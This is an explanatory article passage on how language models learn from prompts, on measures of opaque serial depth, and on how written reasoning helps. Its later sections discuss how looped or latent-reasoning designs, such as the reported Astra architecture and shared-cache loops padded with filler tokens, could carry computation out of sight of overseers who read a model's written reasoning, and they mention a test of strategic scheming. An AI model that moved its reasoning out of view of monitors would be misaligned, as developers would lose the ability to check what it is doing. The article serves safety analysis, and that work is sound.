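The saved state comes from a run that never mentioned Peru, so it can't contain the answer "Lima". If the model still answers "Lima", the state must have specified the task, and the later layers must have retrieved the fact. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the saved state, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. A saved state could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet and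 the researchers inserted the state for capitalising a letter, the model capitalised the given letter 77 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They gave GPT-J examples with shuffled answers, such as "France → Tokyo", then replaced one head's output with its average from correctly paired examples and measured how much the right answer gained. The ten most effective of the model's 448 heads made up the set A, and the function vector for a task t was the sum of their average outputs:

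v(t) = Σₕ∈A average outputₕ(t)

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, without examples in the prompt, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These tests included only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally mentioned tulips and windmills, but with the vector for naming capitals it mentioned Amsterdam.

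The vector does more than raise the scores of all capital cities, although its nearest output words were Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. When Todd and colleagues constructed another vector with the same 100 top words, accuracy fell from 83 to 58 per cent on capitals and from 48 to 5 per cent on antonyms. The original vector therefore carries information about the task beyond its most likely answers. It also had little effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further computation.

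Some of these vectors can be combined. To get the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers calculated

v(last capital) = v(last item) + v(first capital) − v(first item)

GPT-J got 60 per cent of these questions right with the combined vector, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples of the task. When the task was to give the antonym of the last word, the same method got only 7 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent with examples. The successful result shows only that the parts can work together, because the researchers, rather than the model, combined them.

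Finding a task vector doesn't prove that the model is selecting a stored task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small networks in which such a vector also supported perfect performance on new tasks, provided the training was diverse enough and the residual stream and feed-forward layer were large enough. For capitals, we can rule out learning from the prompt only because the prompt doesn't contain the capital being asked for.

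### Wrong labels and invented labels

Classification gives researchers a way to vary what the examples could teach. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognises the task uses the example inputs xᵢ and the labels yᵢ but ignores which label belongs to which input:

p(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, all xᵢ, all yᵢ)

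One experiment isolated task recognition by assigning labels at random, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Another isolated task learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt.

One study tested models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights on 16 sets of questions. Given eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above chance, which it could do by recognising a familiar task and applying what it had learned in training. Larger models and more examples hardly raised this score. Both did raise scores when arbitrary labels were used consistently in place of the usual words. With 16 such examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well as it did with correct labels in ordinary words.

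Reversed labels are a harder test because the model has to go against the labels' usual meanings. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that in earlier experiments small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large enough ones followed it.

Larger models can learn a mapping from the prompt, but the mapping may only give a new label to a distinction the model already makes. For example, a model that already separates praise from complaint needs to learn only that "7" means praise in this prompt. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

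Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show how three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn such a name. Suppose the examples label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", and the last line is a new complaint. In Qwen3-4B, the main steps are as follows:

1. At each label, about 20 attention heads in the middle layers read the preceding sentence and write its class (complaint or compliment) into the residual stream.
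2. At the final arrow, about 90 heads in the upper layers match the class of the new sentence against the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
3. About two dozen heads lower the score of the most recent label, which would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

The second step also depends on a signal that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, the heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour neither label.

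To test the account, Gao and Gao measured the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the examples shifted this difference by 7.18 nats in Qwen. The values that upper-layer heads read at the label positions carried 86 per cent of that shift. When they instead changed one complaint into a compliment but kept its label, the keys carried the effect. Replacing a complaint with another of the same length changed almost nothing, so only the sentence's class mattered.

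As with an induction head, the weights contain the method of matching and copying, while the link between "bar" and complaints exists only in the activations. Here the weights also contain the classes, because the experiments used distinctions that any language model has seen in training, such as animals against food or English against Spanish. Gao and Gao studied two classes at a time, with at most twelve examples. They call the result a lookup, although the model fills the table from the prompt.

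Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that different heads do most of the work for recognition and for learning in models with 3 to 34 billion weights. If a is a head's output, P projects it onto the space spanned by the labels' output vectors u, and y* is the correct label, the two scores are

recognition = ‖P a‖

learning = average over wrong labels y of a · (u(y*) − u(y)) / ‖P a‖

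The recognition score is high for a head that promotes the labels as a group, and the learning score is high for one that favours the right label over the others. The strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average near the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only near the top 50 per cent for learning. This makes sense if every example ends in "Sentiment:" and a label. At the last colon, an induction head that looks for exact token matches will match all the earlier colons and promote "positive" and "negative" alike. To favour the right label, a head has to match the meaning of the sentence, as the upper-layer heads in Gao and Gao's circuit do.

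### Regression by attention

To see whether examples can teach a function rather than a name, researchers train small transformers on regression. Each training sequence contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) generated by a hidden vector w, with some noise:

yᵢ = w · xᵢ + noise

The model has to predict y for a new x. According to Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, earlier work had found that transformers trained on an unlimited supply of vectors w learn to match ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

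ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Because w is a list of continuous numbers drawn at random, a test function is essentially never one from training, so the network can't be retrieving it.

One possible mechanism is gradient descent, the method that training itself uses, carried out on the examples during the forward pass. In the simplest construction, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, credit to von Oswald and colleagues, a single attention layer performs one step. Start with a guess w₀. A step of size η that reduces the squared error on the examples gives

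w₁ = w₀ − η Σᵢ (w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

so the new prediction for x is

w₁ · x = w₀ · x + Σᵢ (−η xᵢ · x) (w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ)

The sum has the form of attention, except that the weights are not exponentiated or made to add up to one. The query is x, and each example has the key −η xᵢ and the value (xᵢ, yᵢ). A final matrix [w₀, −1] turns each value into the error w₀ · xᵢ − yᵢ.

Suppose a prompt contains two one-dimensional examples of y = 3x, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and a query at x = 4. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the layer returns 0.1 × (1 × 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 6) = 6, half the correct value of 12. A second step would raise the output to 9.

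This construction proves that attention can perform a step of gradient descent, but it uses hand-chosen weights, omits the softmax of ordinary attention, and takes vectors of numbers as input instead of text. Matching ridge regression doesn't identify the mechanism either. A single gradient step from zero gives ηXᵀy, without the matrix inverse, so a transformer that matches ridge regression in several dimensions must compute more than that step. These results don't establish that a language model uses gradient descent when it processes examples in a prompt.

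### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues then limited the supply of tasks. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a fixed set of D vectors, w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴰ⁾, each with eight numbers, and gave it up to 16 examples per prompt. The best strategy for the training data is to work out which stored vector produced the examples, and blend the candidates if there is any doubt:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

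This strategy is a form of selection because it only blends slopes seen in training. Suppose a network has trained only on slopes 1 and 2 and then receives the two examples with slope 3. A blend of those slopes can't exceed 2, so the strategy predicts 8 at x = 4. Ridge regression with σ² = 0.25 estimates the slope as 15/5.25 = 2.86 and predicts 11.4.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the blend and failed on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Below it, more training on the same tasks brought the model closer to the blend. Above it, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the blend would have given a lower loss on the training data. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger networks raised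 it, presumably because they had room to store more tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. In each case they calculated what a memorising predictor, which assumes one of the D training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which allows for every possible task, would output. The transformer's output should be a weighted average:

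prediction = s · memorising + (1 − s) · generalising, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

(This η is unrelated to the step size above.) N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K is the complexity of each predictor, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data it needs. Early in training, N is small and the complexity term favours the general method. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor can outweigh its complexity, and the network loses its ability to handle new tasks. This switch comes at

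N* = [log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With more tasks, the memorising predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in fit shrinks, so the model switches to it later. The model may never switch if the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

The researchers fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, for each setting. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs with an R² of 0.97 in regression, 92 per cent agreement in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, including in conditions they had not used for fitting. The formula also led them to dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorisation even with many tasks.

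In this account, training sets s, which determines how much each predictor counts, and the examples in the prompt determine only what each predictor outputs. The fit doesn't show whether the network contains two separate procedures. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does report separate circuits in its small networks, one that recognises a task and one that gathers statistics from the prompt. But two separate procedures won't always be enough to describe a network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a transformer that could solve its task from either the weights or the context eventually used a hybrid of both.

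Nobody can list the tasks in the text that large language models train on, so a threshold of 16,000 regression vectors has no direct equivalent for these models. However, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete while language models train, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

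### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues offer a description that applies to any transformer. Let a(x) be the attention output at the last token without the prompt, a(C, x) the output with the prompt C, and W the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. Leaving out the residual connection, the layer gives the same result without the prompt if we change W by

ΔW = W (a(C, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

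Multiplying W + ΔW by a(x) confirms this, because the last two factors cancel and leave W a(C, x). The change has rank one (a single column multiplied by a single row) and is the smallest that works. With residual connections, the equivalent update also includes a bias vector.

This assumes little, as an example with single numbers shows. If W = 2 and the prompt raises the attention output from 3 to 5, the layer computes 2 × 5 = 10. We could also get 10 by keeping the attention output at 3 and changing the weight to 10/3. Such a weight exists whatever the prompt contains and whatever caused the output to be 5.

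The identity doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for every prompt, including one without examples, and for a network with random weights. The model never computes the update ΔW. Because ΔW depends on x, it changes with each token, whereas a learned rule should carry over from one question to the next. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written that way.

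Their experiments provide evidence, which the identity can't, that the prompt acts much like a reusable weight change in transformers trained on linear regression. The implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from training the feed-forward weights on the same examples. In a one-layer model, the researchers also fitted a single fixed update to as many as 100 queries, and it nearly reproduced the prompt's effect on queries they had left out. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves models trained on language to future work.

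Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tried something similar in language models, changing the matrix that carries attention output back to the residual stream. They found that the examples' effect on each head was stable across different inputs for the same task, and that they could average the updates from separate batches of examples. This is stronger evidence for a common rule than an update that fits one token, but it doesn't distinguish selection from learning. A fixed change that makes a model name capitals would be just as reusable, even though every capital would come from the original weights.

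### Material that exists only in the prompt

A clearer test uses content that the weights can't supply. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models new meanings defined only by the context. Open models encoded these meanings in their activations but had trouble using them to predict the next token or to do a new task that required adapting to an unfamiliar world. The best closed reasoning models couldn't reliably do the second task either. A model can thus extract a new pattern from a prompt without having a procedure for using it.

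*CL-bench* (2026) tests the same ability with realistic material. Its 1,899 tasks depend on knowledge in 500 contexts that was meant to be absent from the models' training. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Both studies date from February 2026, so they don't cover the newest models. There are also about 17 grading criteria per task, and a model may fail for reasons other than not having learned the material. The successes are easier to interpret, because if the contexts were as new as intended, GPT-5.1 must have taken the necessary facts and rules from the prompt, although the skills it used to apply them may well have come from training.

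## How much computation fits between two written tokens

A model that has taken a rule from its prompt still has to apply it, and some rules take many steps. Because unwritten results never return to a lower layer, the number of layers limits how many steps an ordinary transformer can take one after another without writing anything down. If d(l, i) is the longest chain of layers leading to the state at position i after layer l, then

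d(0, i) = 0

d(l, i) = 1 + the largest d(l − 1, j) for any position j up to i

The longest chain therefore has length 1 at every position after the first layer, 2 after the second, and l after layer l. This length doesn't depend on position, so it is the same for a text of a million tokens as for a text of ten. A longer text lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

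Writing a token lifts this limit because the token's embedding enters at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run a chain of computation up to 100,000 layers long, but the chain must pass through a written token at least once every 100 layers.

### What a shallow network can't do

Complexity theorists study the same limit using circuits, which in their field means networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's outputs can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long a computation takes even with unlimited parallel hardware. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that shallow circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute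 in one forward pass. For an input of n tokens, their depth is either constant or proportional to log n, depending on the assumptions.

Some problems, such as planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain, appear to need deeper circuits. This is unproven, and the argument relies on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. The results also concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same, so we can't use them to determine which problems a particular model can solve at a particular input length.

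A problem may also need far fewer layers than a person needs steps. To follow a ball under three cups through 1,024 swaps, a person would go through the swaps one by one. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into 512 pairs, then combine the pairs into 256 groups of four, and finish in ten rounds. So a correct answer to a problem with many steps doesn't prove that the model performed them one at a time.

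### Counting the gates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that doesn't depend on what designers choose to call a layer. They count gates of two kinds. One kind combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and the other applies a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels, because the gates add them in pairs. The depth of a function f is

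Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits of permitted size that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit

The points in the computation that people can read are normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any readable point and the readable points that feed into it.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

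- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 level) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 level), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9, but this is an upper bound, since some other circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels. In fact one does. With fixed weights and a single input, the whole network is a function of one number made of straight pieces, and the rules allow that as a single gate. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably infeasible, so the published figures for real models are upper bounds too. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T tokens of text, they are:

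| Model | Upper bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The logarithm appears because attention sums contributions from all T positions. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 levels to the largest model's bound, an increase of less than 0.2 per cent.

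The definition limits the size of the circuit to a polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table would count as a shallow computation. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so there are 2³⁶⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A circuit with a row for each prompt could compare each token of the input with the corresponding token in the row (1 level), combine the 20 results (5 levels), multiply by the stored answer (1 level) and add up all the rows (360 levels). Its depth would be 367, less than a tenth of the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model, however much reasoning it took to work out the stored answers.

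For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the table would be almost 600,000 levels deep, far deeper than the model. The size limit therefore makes little difference for today's transformers with full-length prompts. It matters more for designs that reason at length without writing, because a table could make all that reasoning look shallow if its size were unlimited.

### Which outputs count as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points we call readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it in up to 48 passes. It carries the draft and a vector for each position from one pass to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound of 608,016 if nobody can read what is carried between passes, 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or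 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

Restricting each vector to its eight most probable tokens did not lower the model's test scores. This supports the lower figure, although many of those eight tokens had no obvious connection with the text. Most of the tokens above a minimum probability were guesses at the final wording.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable only if it meets three conditions:

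- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers have not trained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Developers can apply this rule before training a model, because it depends only on the design and the training plan. But the rule doesn't require the text to make sense, so written reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable.

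Redwood's rules for gates are more generous than DeepMind's. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per vector and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per vector, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more detailed count gives 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. For GPT-3, the formula gives about 8,000, but the safety researcher Fabien Roger once estimated that its forward pass takes about 400 serial operations. We can therefore compare depths only if we calculate them the same way.

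Great depth doesn't guarantee much reasoning either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. This rescaling adds 100 levels of depth twice in each of the model's 61 layers, or 12,200 in total, but it has no learned weights and couldn't carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure.

### Answers without written reasoning

Depth limits how much a model can compute between two written tokens, but only experiments can show what models achieve within that limit. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models perform without written reasoning. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this was 3 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The median forecast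 was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

In September 2026, the team ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. They told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Some of the scores rose enormously:

| Task | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
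|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Predicting the results of software tests | 54 | 98 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to estimate its horizon reliably. On the 31 sets with short answers, the standard calculation gave 2.5 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper limit. The team therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, each taking people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes instead.

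The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they report that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The 19-minute figure assumes ten added sets of imaginary tasks and would roughly double with three. The individual scores are better evidence of a jump, although Astra received a different instruction from earlier models, which the team thinks helped it.

Twenty minutes of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of serial steps in a model, because a person may spend that long on a problem whose answer is stored in the model's weights, or one the model can solve by checking many possibilities at once.

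The team's experiments with filler tokens show how much parallel work can help. They added the numbers 1 to N after the question, before Astra answered. Accuracy in competition mathematics rose by 6.5 percentage points with 50 filler numbers and by 12.4 with 500, but 1,000 gave no further gain. The filler numbers contain no information about the problem, but each adds a column of activations in which the model can work on the question and store results in the cache.

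The longest chain of layers stays the same, so the gain must come from doing more in parallel or from using the available layers more fully. Repeating the question should also add useful positions, because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Extra positions don't always help, though. Ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

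### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or transformer with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds depth without adding weights. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion weights. It has two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. They varied the number of repeats during training, with an average of 32, so a typical forward pass went through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers using the weights of only eight. After training, the model could run with 64 repeats.

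Looping lets a model compute for longer without storing much more. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that reusing layers hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Looping might also help with the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied, because a layer that ran too early to supply the second fact can run again.

A looped transformer still produces a token at the end of its loops and can write out its reasoning. Other designs bypass the text. Meta's COCONUT (2024) feeds the final state back into the first layer in place of a token, so 1,000 such steps have 1,000 times the opaque depth of one forward pass. The full-bandwidth transformer (2026) feeds back both the token and the final state. People can read the token, but the state also carries computation from step to step without passing through text.

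### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra has a looped design. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a commentary published the next day, the report compared the method to Geiping and colleagues' and said that OpenAI limited its use to keep the written reasoning legible.

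Several safety researchers were alarmed, because developers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, explains the fear that vectors of thousands of numbers, which nobody knows how to read, will replace that text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, was more worried that other companies would take the technique further.

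Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't check this claim because OpenAI hasn't published the design of either model. Kahn treats the looping as established, but the words he quotes from Pachocki don't mention it, and Sheffield and colleagues, writing later, still attribute it to press reports. The looping therefore remains unconfirmed. Kahn also says that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, which is wrong for models that loop between tokens and write their reasoning as usual.

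If Pachocki's figure is right, looping itself shouldn't make much difference. A 32-layer block that runs twice is no deeper than 64 separate layers. But Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. Geoffrey Irving, who has consulted experts on circuit complexity, objects that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low.

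The claim about depth may also overlook an important kind of looped model. An ordinary looped model keeps separate keys and values for each loop, so looping only adds layers to the stack. Geiping and colleagues also described a version in which different loops share the cache. Suppose a block of 30 layers runs four times per token, and later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. The first loop at the next token then reads what the fourth loop produced at this one, so information passes from a later loop to an earlier one. The longest unwritten chain grows by three loops, or 90 layers, with every token, and reaches about 90,000 layers after 1,000 tokens. The model would still have to write those tokens, but they could be filler.

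Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text in such a model. Pachocki doesn't specify in his statement whether he measured depth for one token or for a whole answer, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way.

In an independent test posted online in September, Astra could follow about three times as many arithmetic steps as other OpenAI models without writing anything, even after the tester changed the tasks to prevent shortcuts. This seemed to suggest hidden depth, but a model can combine some kinds of steps in parallel, as with the cups, and better training might also explain the difference.

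Astra's longer time horizon doesn't require a hidden channel either. The *Think Fast* experiments on open models suggested, with low confidence, that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. This is close to the estimate for Astra, but the match is partly luck, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep GPT-5.5 is, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

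## Written reasoning, and where its strategies come from

Writing out an intermediate result lets a model's lower layers use it, as looping does in a looped transformer, because a written token enters at the first layer. If a model writes "Lennon" partway through one of Biran and colleagues' two-step questions, even a layer that ran before the model had worked out the name can now use it to recall his wife.

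But the lower layers receive only the identity of the token. For them to use anything else the top layers have computed, the model has to write it out in further tokens.

### Following a chain of arrows

Suppose a prompt lists "A→D, B→F, C→B, D→C, E→A, F→E" and asks where we arrive if we start at A and follow four arrows. An attention head much like an induction head can follow one arrow by finding the entry that begins with the current letter and copying the letter after the arrow. If the model writes down each letter, it can use the same head every time:

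| Forward pass | Last letter in the text | Entry the head finds | Letter the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→D | D |
| 2 | D | D→C | C |
| 3 | C | C→B | B |
| 4 | B | B→F | F |

To follow the chain without writing, the model needs a separate copy of the lookup in a higher layer for each further arrow. It could save layers by first joining the arrows in pairs (A to C, C to F), as with the swapped cups, but a long enough chain would still use up all its layers. If it writes, it can follow a thousand arrows with the same head, a thousand tokens and some way of counting, because the text records how far it has got and the weights need to store only a single step.

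*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) summarises what theorists have proved about this loop for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth and moderate size can handle. With written steps, they can solve every problem in P, the class that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Proofs of this kind construct weights that imitate a known algorithm, but they don't show that training would find those weights, and the model may have to write a very long text.

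The new theorems in that paper support the opposite view. Yu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of weights a fixed-precision transformer needs to answer all N questions in a set correctly grows in proportion to N, whether or not it writes out steps. We would expect this for questions with no pattern, because no procedure can replace a table of the answers.

They also describe reasoning as "essentially a memorization problem", but by their definition a model has memorised a set of questions if it answers them all correctly. A model that evaluates 3 + (2 − 1) × 5 by writing 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8 would meet this definition, so their theorems can't be used to tell a stored answer from a stored procedure.

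### Writing in order to remember

If written text carries intermediate results, models that write at length should be better at keeping track of things. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that on five tasks testing recall and the tracking of changing states, versions of a model trained to reason in writing consistently beat versions trained only to follow instructions, often by a wide margin.

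However, written reasoning also helps with questions that need no intermediate steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that can run with written reasoning switched on or off. Most questions were about a single obscure fact, such as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was right. Reasoning increased the number of questions the models could answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. The researchers found no sign that questions labelled as complex benefited more than simple ones.

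Some of this gain doesn't depend on what the model writes. When the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its first-attempt accuracy was 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and 55.4 per cent on another, compared with 20.6 and 45.7 per cent with no reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra positions must have contributed. In a related comparison, the model scored 27.9 and 56.9 per cent with ordinary reasoning. Filler therefore seems to provide most of the benefit on a first attempt, although the model reached more of the answers with real reasoning when it had many attempts.

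The content of the reasoning helps too. Without reasoning, Gemini named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement revealing the answer and gave Gemini the other facts from the list with reasoning switched off. Gemini again answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across all the questions, such short lists of facts recovered most of the gains from reasoning.

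Birendra's name must already have been in the weights, but the model needed to write something that led to it. False facts in its reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, 71.1 per cent of the reasoning texts that contained only correct facts ended in the right answer, compared with 32.2 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Much of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap was much smaller, though still present, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

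### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A fact such as Birendra's place in the line of kings has to come from training, but it is less clear where a method comes from. One way to find out is to estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished weights. For a training document z, the influence on an answer is

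influence(z) = ∇log p(answer | question)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Each gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would most quickly make the answer, or the document, more probable. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for the loss rising faster when the weights change in some directions than in others. A document has a high influence if counting it slightly more in training would have made the answer more probable.

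Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The documents that influenced a model's answers to factual questions tended to state the fact, while those that influenced its answers to reasoning questions tended to demonstrate a procedure for solving such problems. This makes sense because a page that works out the slope of one line can help with any other line, whereas a page that gives the height of one mountain helps with only that mountain.

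This is evidence against the idea that models recall the answers to reasoning questions, but it also suggests that they learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports this link by controlling the training data. It reports that first training transformers on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improves their algorithmic skills, and that which skills improve depends on the kind of sequence. Neither study shows what happens when a model later learns from its own attempts, which is how developers train today's reasoning models.

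### Does reinforcement learning add strategies?

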